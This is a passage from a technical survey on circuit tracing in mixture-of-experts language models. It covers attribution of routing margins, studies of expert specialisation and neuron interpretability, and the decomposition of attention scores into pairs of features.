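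Suppose we freeze the denominator of the normalisation in front of the router at its recorded value n*, as circuit tracing does for other normalisation steps, and write γ for the learned scale that multiplies each entry of the stream. The stream is a sum of parts cₖ, which are the token's embedding, the output of each attention head, the features of earlier expert layers and the error terms. Expert i's score is then

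rᵢ = bᵢ + Σₖ wᵢ · (γ ⊙ cₖ) / n*

Whether B or C runs depends only on the difference between their scores, so we subtract one from the other:

m = r_B − r_C = (b_B − b_C) + Σₖ (w_B − w_C) · (γ ⊙ cₖ) / n*

The input to an ordinary feature has the same form, with the feature's encoder vector in place of w_B − w_C. The routing margin m can therefore be a target node in the graph, and the edge to it from an earlier feature s is

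A(s→m) = aₛ × Σ dₛᵀ J (w_B − w_C)

J is the same frozen Jacobian as before, except that its last step is the normalisation before the router. The bias difference is a constant that does not depend on the prompt.

In the three-expert example, B scored 1.0 and C scored 0.95, a margin of 0.05. The table splits this margin into invented contributions, with the biases set to zero.

| Source | Contribution to B's score | Contribution to C's score | Contribution to the margin |
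|---|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.40 |
| Feature Q | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Token embedding | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Attention head | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Error nodes | 0.05 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The attention head contributes more to C's score than any other source, but it raises B's score by the same amount, so it has no effect on the choice. The target should therefore be the margin between the two scores, not B's score alone. P favours B and Q favours C by nearly the same amount, so the error nodes decide the choice. Without them, the margin would be −0.01 and C would run instead.

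Pruning could hide the effect of the error nodes because they supply only 7% of the margin's incoming influence by absolute value, compared with 46% from P, 34% from Q and 13% from the embedding. When a margin is small, a graph can look well explained even though its unexplained part determined the routing.

Only C could replace B here, but a layer that runs 8 of its 128 experts has 120 unselected ones. Lasy and colleagues define any expert's margin as its score minus the k-th highest score among all the other experts, where k is the number that run. This gives A a margin of 2.0 − 0.95 = 1.05, B a margin of 0.05 and C a margin of −0.05. Changing a feature can also change the score that is subtracted. Removing P would lower B to 0.50 and C to 0.85, so C would replace B, but in a larger layer some other expert might overtake both.

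### Which components drive routing

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the factual-recall scores described earlier, applied this kind of decomposition to four open models in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*. They split each expert's score into contributions from the token embedding, every earlier attention layer and every earlier expert layer. They then split each attention layer's share among its heads, and each head's share among the tokens it read from. An expert layer's share is divided among the experts that ran, each scaled by its routing weight. The same method could be extended to neurons, but they leave that to later work.

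They measure a component's influence by the variance of the amounts it adds to the scores of all the experts in a layer. The attention head in the table adds the same amount to both scores, so its variance is zero. A drawback is that the measure also counts experts that have no chance of being selected. Raising a bottom-ranked expert's score from −5 to −3 increases the variance without changing which experts run. A margin avoids this problem but explains only one choice.

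The four models were OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, which have between 8 and 128 routed experts per layer. For most measurements, Li and colleagues used 5,000 passages of web text, each cut to 32 tokens. They reported the first token separately because it behaved very differently from the rest.

The token's own embedding strongly affected routing in the first two expert layers, but its influence then fell quickly. After the first few layers, earlier expert layers usually influenced routing more than attention layers did. Attention layers had the most influence on nearby routers. In OLMoE, the most influential attention layer was usually the one immediately before the router, in the same block.

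Some experts influenced routing well beyond the next layer. In OLMoE (counting layers from zero), expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 affected routing around layer 6 more than routing in the layers directly after them. In the Qwen model, expert 92 in layer 2 had the most influence of any expert on routing in all the later layers. These experts tend to write unusually large vectors, but size alone does not explain their influence. One DeepSeek expert known for its extreme outputs ranked only 55th in its influence on the next layer's routing.

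Li and colleagues also looked at attention heads whose function they could identify. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads in OLMoE copy "Mary" to the end. These heads also had a comparatively strong influence on routing in the last expert layer. The same head can therefore help produce the answer and choose the experts, but a graph with frozen routing would show only the first effect.

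They ran causal tests only on OLMoE. In one test, they zeroed each layer-1 expert's contributions to later router scores, one expert at a time, and recorded how far the top eight experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 moved in the ranking. Expert 9 had by far the largest effect. Across the layer-1 experts, the variance measure and the change in ranking had rank correlations of 0.595, 0.708 and 0.580 for the three layers. This supports the measure, but it doesn't show what the model would do without a given expert.

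Another test came closer to that by replacing an expert's output with zeros. Removing expert 9 from layer 1 eliminated its own long-range influence and that of layer 4. Removing expert 14 from layer 4 nearly eliminated layer 1's influence. Removing a different layer-1 expert, the second most influential on layer 10, left both patterns in place. Li and colleagues conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 and that they strongly affect later routing only when both are present. A graph with margin nodes should show this as a path from expert 9 to the margin of expert 14 and then to the margins of later experts.

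Close routing decisions may matter less than they appear to. When researchers swapped OLMoE's eighth-ranked expert for the ninth, the tenth or even the last, the pattern of influence on later layers barely changed, which they attribute to redundancy among the selected experts. But that result is an average over many tokens, and Xu and colleagues found that replacing experts on individual prompts caused later layers to switch experts.

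### Which features predict an expert

A decomposition into heads and experts might explain a choice by pointing to expert 9 in layer 1, which means little to a reader who doesn't know what that expert does. Lasy and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features instead, whose meanings people can look up. Their method, RouterInterp, estimates how much removing a feature would lower an expert's margin:

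c = z_f × d_f · ∇m

Here z_f is the feature's activation, d_f is its decoder vector and ∇m is the gradient of the margin. This is essentially the edge into a margin node. RouterInterp then scores each feature for an expert by taking the feature's average positive contribution on tokens that go to the expert and subtracting the same average on tokens that don't. It assigns each feature to at most one expert and keeps the 45 highest-scoring features for each expert.

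On five layers of gpt-oss-20b, features chosen by margin attribution predicted routing better than features chosen by two simpler methods, although the three methods converged once the feature sets were large. One of the simpler methods ranked features by how much more active they were on an expert's tokens, and the other by the similarity between their decoder vectors and the router vector. The result is some evidence that margin edges identify the right features, but the test only measured prediction and did not change the features to see how routing responded.

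The results also bear on what experts specialise in. A natural guess is that each expert handles one subject, such as medicine or code. Lasy and colleagues propose instead that each expert serves a disjoint collection of narrow features, which they call the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis. They give two reasons to expect this:

- Features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much with each other, just as features can share neurons.
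- Training often penalises uneven use of the experts. If a batch of text covers few subjects, this penalty pushes tokens on the same subject towards different experts.

One randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, electronic components, and words for injuries.

To test the hypothesis more broadly, they took the 20 most predictive features for each expert, had a language model describe them, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with one subject would have all 20 features in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over 16.6 clusters on average. The averages were 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b at layer 20 and 10.8 in OLMoE at layer 15. Experts are far from specializing in one subject, but their features are more closely related than a random selection would be.

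Lasy and colleagues also trained a simple classifier for each expert to predict whether the router would select it. The table gives the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls as false alarms or misses increase.

| What the classifier reads | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Strongest entries of the residual stream | 0.666 | 0.586 |
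| Strongest principal components of the stream | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The features' advantage over the stream's own entries depends on the quality of the autoencoder. At layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the autoencoder reconstructs the stream worst, its features scored 0.439 and the stream's own entries scored 0.559. Routing also depends on many features at once. At layer 12, keeping only the strongest feature on each token gave a score of 0.185, compared with 0.730 for all 128 active features. A margin node may therefore have many small incoming edges, which would make it hard to prune. The autoencoders also read the stream before the layer's attention heads and the router reads it after them, so the features omit what those heads add. In OLMoE, Li and colleagues found that the heads in the router's own layer were the most influential among the attention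 layers.

To explain an expert's routing to people, Claude Sonnet 5 read examples for each of the expert's features and wrote a description of when the expert runs. GPT-5.6 Luna then used the description to judge whether the expert ran in new passages, 15 where it did and 85 where it didn't. On gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.492, compared with 0.299 for a list of the tokens that most often go to the expert.

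Lasy and colleagues report this gain as about 65%. An abstract of the work for the ICML conference gives 57%, and the longer paper does not discuss the difference. However, the gain varies from 42% at layer 20 to 80% at layer 4, so averaging over different layers could explain the difference. The baseline is also weak. Always answering yes would score 0.26, and a language model's summary of common token pairs scored 0.417. The gain over that summary is 18%. The descriptions capture part of the routing, but they miss many cases and raise many false alarms.

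### What the router can and cannot read

A feature can affect a margin only through the part of its direction that the router reads. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, turn this into an exact split of the residual stream. Stack a layer's router vectors as the rows of a matrix R and compute its singular value decomposition, R = U Σ Vᵀ, keeping only the nonzero singular values. The matrix P = V Vᵀ projects any vector onto the space that the rows span, so the stream divides into

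x = P x + (I − P) x

Ye and colleagues call the first part control and the second content. R times the content part is zero, so content can't affect which experts run in that layer, whatever it represents. For the same reason, (w_B − w_C) · d = (w_B − w_C) · P d for any feature direction d, so a feature that lies entirely in the content part has no edge to any margin in that layer.

The control part is small because its dimension can't exceed the number of experts. It has at most 32 of the stream's 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b, and at most 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The rest of the stream still matters because the selected experts read both parts.

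Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on the control and content parts in six models to predict the highest-scoring expert. The control part predicted the current layer's expert about 99% of the time, as expected, and the next layer's about 35% of the time. The content part predicted the next layer's expert 65% to 75% of the time. The researchers infer that experts turn content into the control signal for the next layer, and that control changes from layer to layer while content accumulates.

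The split is exact, but this interpretation is less certain. An accuracy of 35% is well above chance with at least 32 experts, so the control part carries information about the next choice. The content part also has far more dimensions for a classifier to use. And each router reads different directions, so the next layer's router may be able to read content from one layer without any expert transforming it. Li and colleagues' decomposition could help settle this, because it separates what the experts in between wrote from what was already in the stream.

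Their evidence about what the two parts mean is clearer. Language, token identity and position were easier to read from the content part, especially in the middle layers. When they clustered tokens across layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, the content clusters were mostly repeats of one token and averaged 1.1 distinct tokens in a sample of ten. The control clusters averaged 4.3 and grouped different words with similar roles. Routing in these layers seems to depend more on a token's role in its context than on its identity, which fits the poor results that Lasy and colleagues got from token statistics.

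### Why routers and experts agree

The router's directions may do more than choose experts, despite what the split into control and content suggests. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) give reasons for this in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. During training, any weight vector that multiplies the stream x gets an update proportional to x. Expert i's router vector and its neurons' input weights both multiply x, so a token that the expert processes updates both along that token's x. Experts that don't run get no such update from that token. Over many steps, a router vector and its expert's input weights both become weighted sums of the tokens the expert has processed.

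If so, a token with a high router score should also drive the expert's neurons more strongly. Ahrac and colleagues found this correlation in OLMoE, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In OLMoE, they then removed the router's direction from the selected experts' inputs, keeping the selection and the routing weights fixed. In 15 of the 16 layers, the model's prediction error rose 1.6 to 54 times as much as it typically did when they removed other directions that the same experts read.

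The router's directions therefore carry information that the experts use, so "control" and "content" overlap. A feature that shifts the routing margin toward expert B may also be processed by B's neurons, and it would then need both a routing edge and a content edge.

The method used to balance load across experts also affects the margin. A common method adds a penalty to the training loss that updates every router vector on every token, including those of experts that did not run. Ahrac and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models that differed only in the balancing method. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the penalty, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it. When router vectors are as similar as they were with the penalty, a large part of each expert's score is common to all experts. This part cancels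 in the margin, which is another reason to attribute the margin.

The model without the penalty balanced its load by raising the biases of underused experts and lowering those of overused ones. In such a model, the bias term in the margin can reflect how heavily an expert was used in training, which is unrelated to the prompt.

Geometry also helps to explain choices among experts with similar scores. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) summarised each expert by 128 directions typical of the tokens routed to it, and measured how much of a new token's vector those directions capture. The experts' directions overlap heavily in all six models studied. Even so, in all 39 comparisons across OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, the last expert selected captured more of what the higher-ranked experts had missed than the strongest unselected expert did. This advantage was smaller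 than when they replaced the higher-ranked experts with others, apparently because the higher-ranked experts already cover much the same directions. The choice of the last expert is therefore not arbitrary, though it may add few new directions.

### Joining routing edges to content edges

None of these studies builds a graph with both routing and content edges. Li and colleagues trace routing scores to components that have no labels. Lasy and colleagues use labelled features, but they average each feature's effect over many tokens and don't follow it through a single prompt. The other three studies describe which directions matter to a router or an expert, but don't trace where those directions come from.

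Edges into a margin node follow from the equations above, but edges out of it are harder to determine. In the three-expert example, lowering B's score by 0.05, just enough to tie with C, reduces the later feature's input of 1.269 by only about 0.01. Any further drop replaces B with C and reduces the input by another 1.04. An ordinary edge gives a linear contribution, so it can represent the small change but not the large one.

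One solution would be to mark the margin as a condition on every node inside expert B, rather than as a contribution to the later feature's input. The graph could then show the size of the jump alongside the margin. The content edges would still sum to the feature's input, and a reader could follow the routing edges back to see why B ran.

Such a graph would also be large. Gemma 4 26B-A4B selects eight routed experts in each of 30 layers, which makes 240 margins per token and 4,800 for a 20-token prompt. A researcher could limit the graph to the few experts that dominate each layer. Those experts probably have large margins, so the features that led to their selection should be easier to identify than those for an expert selected by a small margin.

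Like other edges that pass through attention, the routing edges could show that an earlier token raised the router's score for expert B, but not why an attention head attended to that token.

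## Whether experts are easier to interpret than dense layers

An attribution graph is hard to read when its nodes are hard to interpret, and the nodes in the published graphs of expert models are the experts' own neurons. If these neurons were easier to interpret than those of a dense layer, expert models might be easier to trace despite their routers. Several researchers argue that they are, because routing discourages polysemantic neurons.

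### The argument from routing

The argument runs as follows:

1. The router runs only a few experts on each token, so an expert's neurons are idle on all the tokens that go elsewhere.
2. Those neurons only have to represent features that occur on the expert's own tokens, so fewer features compete for them.
3. With less competition, sharing neurons saves less, and training can give more features a neuron of their own.
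4. The tokens that reach an expert have something in common, so its clean neurons add up to a job that people can describe.
5. A circuit made of clean neurons in a few describable experts needs fewer nodes and is easier to read.

Papers often conflate the claims that neurons are cleaner (steps 1 to 3), that whole experts are meaningful (step 4), and that circuits are simpler (step 5). Either of the first two can be true without the one after it. For example, an expert could have one clean neuron for closing brackets, one for Polish surnames and one for chemical suffixes, but no single function as a whole.

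The second step also depends on the comparison. Suppose a dense layer has 8,000 neurons for 64,000 features, or eight features per neuron. Compare it with a layer of 64 experts that have 1,000 neurons each. Eight experts run on each token, so this layer uses the same number of neurons per token as the dense one. If the router divides the features evenly, each expert has 1,000 features for 1,000 neurons, so every feature could have its own neuron. A dense layer with 64,000 neurons could do the same, but it would take eight times as much computation. The benefit therefore comes from having more neurons, which routing allows without running more of them on each token. It disappears if each feature occurs on tokens that go to eight different experts, because each expert then has to represent 8,000 features, or eight per neuron again. Lasy and colleagues' hypothesis that experts serve disjoint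 sets of narrow features describes the favourable case.

### Superposition in small models

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the steps about competition on toy networks. The input is a list of numbers, each standing for one feature and most of them zero. An expert compresses the list x to m numbers and then tries to recover it:

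h = W x,  x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

A fully represented feature adds about 1 to the sum of the squared entries of W. Dividing that sum by m gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition.

In the main comparison, every network had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense network used all 20 dimensions on each input, while the others split them among 4, 10 or 20 experts and ran 1, 2 or 5 of these. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose. The dense network also reconstructed the input better at every level of sparsity, although the gap shrank with more experts. The experts had less superposition partly because they represented fewer features.

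The measure itself is uncertain for two of the networks. For experts, Chaudhari and colleagues compute

features per dimension = (1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wₑ‖² / m

where k is the number of experts that run. They describe pₑ both as the probability that expert e runs, which sums to k over the experts, and as its average routing weight, which sums to 1. If they used the routing weight, the division by k makes the networks with two and five running experts look two and five times cleaner than they are. The comparison with the four-expert network would stand, since k is 1 there.

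The paper also uses "monosemantic" to mean that a feature is not in superposition. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so this experiment supports the idea that features compete less, but it doesn't show that neurons are less polysemantic.

A further experiment on 1,000 toy experts gives limited support to the claim that whole experts are meaningful. With ordinary random initial weights, 461 of them represented no feature cleanly. Experts that represented one feature cleanly ran on about 10% of all inputs, 67% of inputs where only that feature was active, and 18% of inputs where other features were active too, as they would be on a real token. Chaudhari and colleagues also show that a network can avoid superposition entirely by having one expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features and five active at a time, that would take about 75 million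 experts.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a five-layer expert model and a five-layer dense model with the same number of active parameters on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's-style stories. They compared the third layer's outputs with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations from two models at once. Each feature has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for each model. If one vector is much longer than the other, the feature belongs mainly to the model with the longer vector.

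The crosscoder found 910 features specific to the expert model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones. These labels are loose. Under the study's thresholds, a feature counts as specific to the expert model even if its decoder vector for the dense model is up to 60% as long as its vector for the expert model. Some "shared" features had decoder vectors that pointed in opposite directions in the two models.

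The study's abstract concludes that the expert model has "more specialized, focused representations". The smaller number of expert-specific features fits the toy result that experts represent less. But we would expect specialised features to fire rarely, and the expert-specific features fired more often than shared ones, while dense-specific features fired less often. The researchers left the question of what the features respond to for future work. Like the residual-stream autoencoders described earlier, a crosscoder also can't show which expert wrote a feature, so the study can't settle whether individual neurons or experts are clean.

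### Cleaner neurons

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) ran the most direct test on full-size models in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They compared six expert models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX denominators, function definitions and words in capitals. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between tokens with the concept and tokens without it, then trained a probe (a simple classifier) on only the top k. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for it.

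Herbst and colleagues repeated this in every layer, and in every expert of the expert models, and kept the best score. With one neuron, the expert models often came close to their best possible F1 score, while the dense models did much worse. The gap narrowed as k grew towards 64. OLMoE-1B-7B beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters on each token. Expert models that ran a smaller share of their experts scored higher, and Mixtral, which runs two of eight, scored lowest among them.

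Part of this advantage may come from searching over more candidates. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, so its score for each concept is the best of 6,144 probes, compared with 36 for the dense Qwen3-4B. It also has about 13 times as many neurons to choose from. The comparison between OLMoE and OLMo-7B has a similar problem, because OLMoE has three times as many neurons.

The probes for experts also use less data. Herbst and colleagues started with 5,000 tokens per concept and kept only those that the router sent to the expert being probed. In the Qwen expert model, this leaves about 312 tokens for an average expert, and a quarter of them, 78, are used for testing. They describe no separate set for choosing the best expert, so the highest of 6,144 noisy scores is probably too high. In Mixtral, an average expert gets 1,250 tokens and there are only 256 probes. The search would therefore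 make sparser routing look better even if all the neurons were equally clean.

Filtering can also upset the balance between tokens with and without the concept. On a balanced set, a classifier that always answers yes has an F1 score of 0.67. If 90% of the tokens routed to an expert are positive examples, the same classifier scores 0.95. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens after filtering, some high scores may reflect which tokens the router sent to the expert. Repeating the whole search with shuffled concept labels would show how much the search contributes to the scores. Reporting each probe's gain over always answering yes would account for the imbalance.

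Shabalin and Piotrowski's word-pair test, mentioned earlier, is harder to pass by luck. They took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words occur together far more often than chance would predict. For each phrase, they collected 1,600 examples of the phrase and 800 of each word without the other. They then found the single neuron in the first six layers that best separated the phrase from the other examples. The neuron counted as a match only if the text that activated it most strongly in a large separate sample contained the phrase.

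| Units searched | Units per layer | Phrases matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B neurons (dense) | 10,240 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B neurons (dense) | 9,728 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, routed experts' neurons | 90,112 | 20.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, other neurons | 2,112 | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary transcoder | about 262,000 | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Matryoshka transcoder | about 262,000 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope transcoder | about 262,000 | 75.6% |

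The "other neurons" in Gemma 4 are apparently those of the shared expert, though they are labeled only "neurons" in the results. If so, they serve as a control within the same model, because the shared expert runs on every token, as a dense layer does. These neurons match about as rarely as dense ones.

The routed experts have about 43 times as many neurons as the shared expert, so this difference could again come from the number of candidates. But the transcoder results suggest that having more candidates is not enough by itself. The ordinary Qwen transcoder has more features than Gemma 4 has routed neurons, yet it matched only 2.6% of phrases. The Matryoshka version, which is also trained to reconstruct the layer from smaller subsets of its features, matched 21.7%. Routing therefore seems a plausible cause of the 20.1%, although a single expert model is weak evidence.

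Even so, four-fifths of the phrases had no matching neuron, and the test uses only each neuron's strongest example. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the result preliminary. It is evidence about whether neurons are cleaner, but it doesn't show what an expert does as a whole.

### Meaningful experts

Herbst and colleagues then treated the expert as the unit of analysis. They measured expert i's contribution to a token as gᵢ‖fᵢ(x)‖, the length of the weighted vector it adds to the residual stream. For each expert, a language model read 20 of the text snippets where this contribution was largest, along with the words the expert promoted there, and wrote a one-sentence label. In a second pass, they gave the model the label and asked it to distinguish 10 more high-contribution snippets from 10 on which other experts had been active.

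Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and a Qwen expert responds to Iranian provinces and counties. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology.

These scores cover only an expert's strongest activity, since the snippets are its top 40 among roughly 62,500. Always answering yes would score 0.67. The descriptions that Lasy and colleagues tested on gpt-oss-20b averaged only 0.49, but their test was harder. It involved predicting when an expert ran at all, with far more negative examples, which is closer to what a person reading a circuit needs. Some labels also failed. For example, the model described one OLMoE expert as predicting verbs of achievement after words such as "can" and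 "to". The expert promoted verbs of all kinds in that position, so the label picked out only a tenth of the true examples.

To test whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences from the labels alone. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the tested expert should run on "the" and promote "room". They tried 20 sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts and ranked the experts in a layer by their direct contribution to the target word. The tested expert was usually among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it didn't run 80% of the time.

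Eight experts run in each OLMoE layer, so ranking in the top eight means little more than that the expert ran. The 80% figure is also unremarkable, since an expert picked at random would be left out 87.5% of the time. The router did consistently pick the expert on sentences written for it, which is a useful finding. The researchers call this causal attribution, but they never removed an expert to see whether the prediction changed.

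Another piece of their evidence that experts perform narrow tasks is weaker than it looks. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words an expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But merging clusters can only hide differences between two distributions, so using more clusters tends to produce a larger measured difference whatever the experts do.

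*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, finds specialisation at a different level. They scored every routed neuron in six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. A neuron's score for a domain is

I = ‖w‖ × √(Σ (g a)²)

where a is the neuron's activation, g its expert's routing weight, w the vector it writes, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the domain. They then took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, whereas different domains shared 15–24%. Random choice would give about 6%.

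So the same neurons do matter again and again for a domain, but they don't fill up experts of their own. Zhou and colleagues looked at the neurons that were selected for one domain only, which made up 28–40% of each domain's set. Between 66% and 83% of them sat in experts where that domain had more than its proportional share. An expert can meet this condition for mathematics and still hold many neurons that matter for medicine or code. These experts also received more of the tokens from their favoured domain, by 4 to 26 percentage points, so routing leans towards domains without dividing along them. (These are the figures in the results. The introduction gives slightly different ranges.)

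Neurons selected on two samples from the same domain overlapped 22 to 40 percentage points more than they would if the samples shared only their experts and the neurons within them were chosen at random. A label for the whole expert would miss this structure within it. Neurons selected on multiple-choice questions overlapped by only 35% with those selected on free-form text about the same subject, compared with more than 60% between samples in the same format.

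Both studies can be right. An expert might close LaTeX brackets where it writes most strongly and do a mixture of other work on its remaining tokens, which together count for a lot in Zhou and colleagues' scores. The label would then be a poor guide to what the expert does when it appears in a graph for an ordinary prompt. Zhou and colleagues' result also doesn't show that each neuron responds to only one thing. A neuron that matters for mathematics might respond to digits, to equals signs or to several unrelated things.

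Checkpoints from OLMoE's pre-training give another reason for caution about labelling whole experts. Between successive checkpoints, the ranking of neurons changed more than the ranking of experts, with a median correlation of 0.94 for neurons and 0.99 for experts. From the first checkpoint to the last, the neuron correlation was only 0.34. Neuron rankings also changed in periods when routing barely did, so an expert can keep its rank while the ranking of its neurons changes.

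### Simpler circuits

None of these studies compares the circuits of a mixture-of-experts model with those of a dense one. The closest evidence is that influence is concentrated in a few experts in the Gemma 4 graphs, but this doesn't establish how many neurons a circuit needs.

Cleaner neurons could even make a circuit larger. If tokens that carry a plural subject go to several experts, each of those experts may need its own neuron for "plural", and a graph would have to show all of them. Tracing the circuit also requires accounting for how the router assigns tokens to experts.

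Treating whole experts as nodes, as Herbst and colleagues propose for future work, would shrink the graph. OLMoE has 16 layers and runs eight experts in each, so a token would have at most 128 expert nodes, compared with 131,072 neurons. But an expert has no single direction that it reads or writes, so the edges between experts would change from prompt to prompt. The graph would show which experts influenced which others, but not what passed between them.

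A fair test would use the subject-verb agreement task that Arora and colleagues traced in Llama. A researcher could freeze the routing in OLMoE, then count the neurons that OLMoE and the dense OLMo models each need to reach the same faithfulness, including any needed to explain the routing. If OLMoE needed fewer, that would directly support the claim about circuits.

### Training experts to be interpretable

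Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, build the argument into the model. Their design, MoE-X, starts from the observation that an expert layer equals one very wide layer in which most neurons are off. They make two changes to increase the share that are off. Experts use ReLU, and the router picks the experts it expects to have the fewest active neurons. It estimates that number for expert j as

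D × Φ(mⱼ / sⱼ), with mⱼ = μⱼ · x and sⱼ² = Σᵢ vⱼᵢ xᵢ²

Here D is the number of neurons in the expert, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μⱼ and vⱼ are the mean and variance of the expert's input weights across its neurons. This estimate avoids having to run every expert.

This router is not linear in the residual stream, so the routing edges described earlier don't apply directly. Freezing each sⱼ at its value on the prompt would probably repair them. Φ increases with its input, so the ranking of experts depends only on mⱼ/sⱼ, which is linear in x when sⱼ is fixed.

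Yang and colleagues first tested the design on small models trained to predict chess moves, where the true state of the board is known. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, averaged over properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board. All the models in the table used the same number of parameters on each input.

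| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Experts with the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Experts with ReLU only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary experts beat the dense model on both coverage and reconstruction, which is good evidence that they have cleaner neurons for the same amount of compute. MoE-X barely improves coverage over them, and most of its gain in reconstruction comes from ReLU. Width also matters independently of routing. In a preliminary experiment, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, although it ran twice as many neurons as the models in the table.

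On ordinary text, a language model could describe neurons in the smaller MoE-X about as accurately as sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2, and it described those in the larger MoE-X more accurately. Both versions predicted text better than GPT-2 models of the corresponding size, but they used 45% and 57% more parameters per token. Ordinary expert models of the same size are a better baseline for measuring how much interpretability worsens prediction. Compared with these, the smaller MoE-X had worse perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on three of four datasets, by up to 9%. The larger one was worse on two and better on two.

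That is a modest drawback, but the design changes the router and the activation function, so a developer has to train a new model to use it. The largest MoE-X used 555 million parameters per token, less than a fifth as many as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Yang and colleagues scored its neurons individually and did not trace circuits through them.

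## Tracing where attention looks

An attention head computes its attention pattern by comparing vectors at different positions, and circuit tracing freezes that pattern. To explain why a head reads from one token rather than another, we have to trace the comparison itself.

### Queries, keys and values

Each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors. Write x_t for the stream at the position that is reading and xᵢ for the stream at a position it can read from. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) calls the three matrices the query, key and value projections:

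q_t = W_Q x_t,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

The head scores each position, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values:

s(t,i) = q_t · kᵢ / √p

α(t,i) = exp(s(t,i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(t,j)), summed over all positions j up to t

output at t = W_O Σᵢ α(t,i) vᵢ

Here p is the number of entries in the query, and W_O maps the sum back to the width of the residual stream. The weights α are the attention pattern. Queries and keys affect only these weights, while the values carry the information that moves. If we freeze the weights at their recorded values α*, the output becomes Σᵢ α*(t,i) W_O W_V xᵢ, which is linear in the residual stream at every position. If transcoders also replace the feed-forward layers, one forward and one backward pass are enough to find and evaluate a circuit, as *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024)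 points out.

The drawback of freezing attention patterns is clearest when the answer depends on which position a head reads. When asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B". Its original attribution graph has a strong edge from the "B" token to the output "B". That edge is correct, since attention did copy the letter. But we would expect the same kind of edge from "A" if the model had wrongly chosen 1776, so the graph leaves out how the model chose 1945, the only step that required knowledge of history.

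### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The score before the softmax is easier to explain than the final weight. Combine the two matrices and the constant into one fixed matrix for each head, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K / √p. The score is then

s(t,i) = x_tᵀ W_QK xᵢ

This is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x_t if we hold xᵢ fixed and linear in xᵢ if we hold x_t fixed. Now use a sparse autoencoder to write the stream at each position as a sum of features, a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of parts. For feature m at the reading position and feature n at the earlier one, the term is

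zₘ zₙ (dₘᵀ W_QK dₙ)

where z is a feature's activation and d its decoder vector. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the fixed product is 0.25, the pair adds 1.5 to the score. All the terms together add up exactly to the score, provided that we freeze any normalisation in front of the queries and keys.

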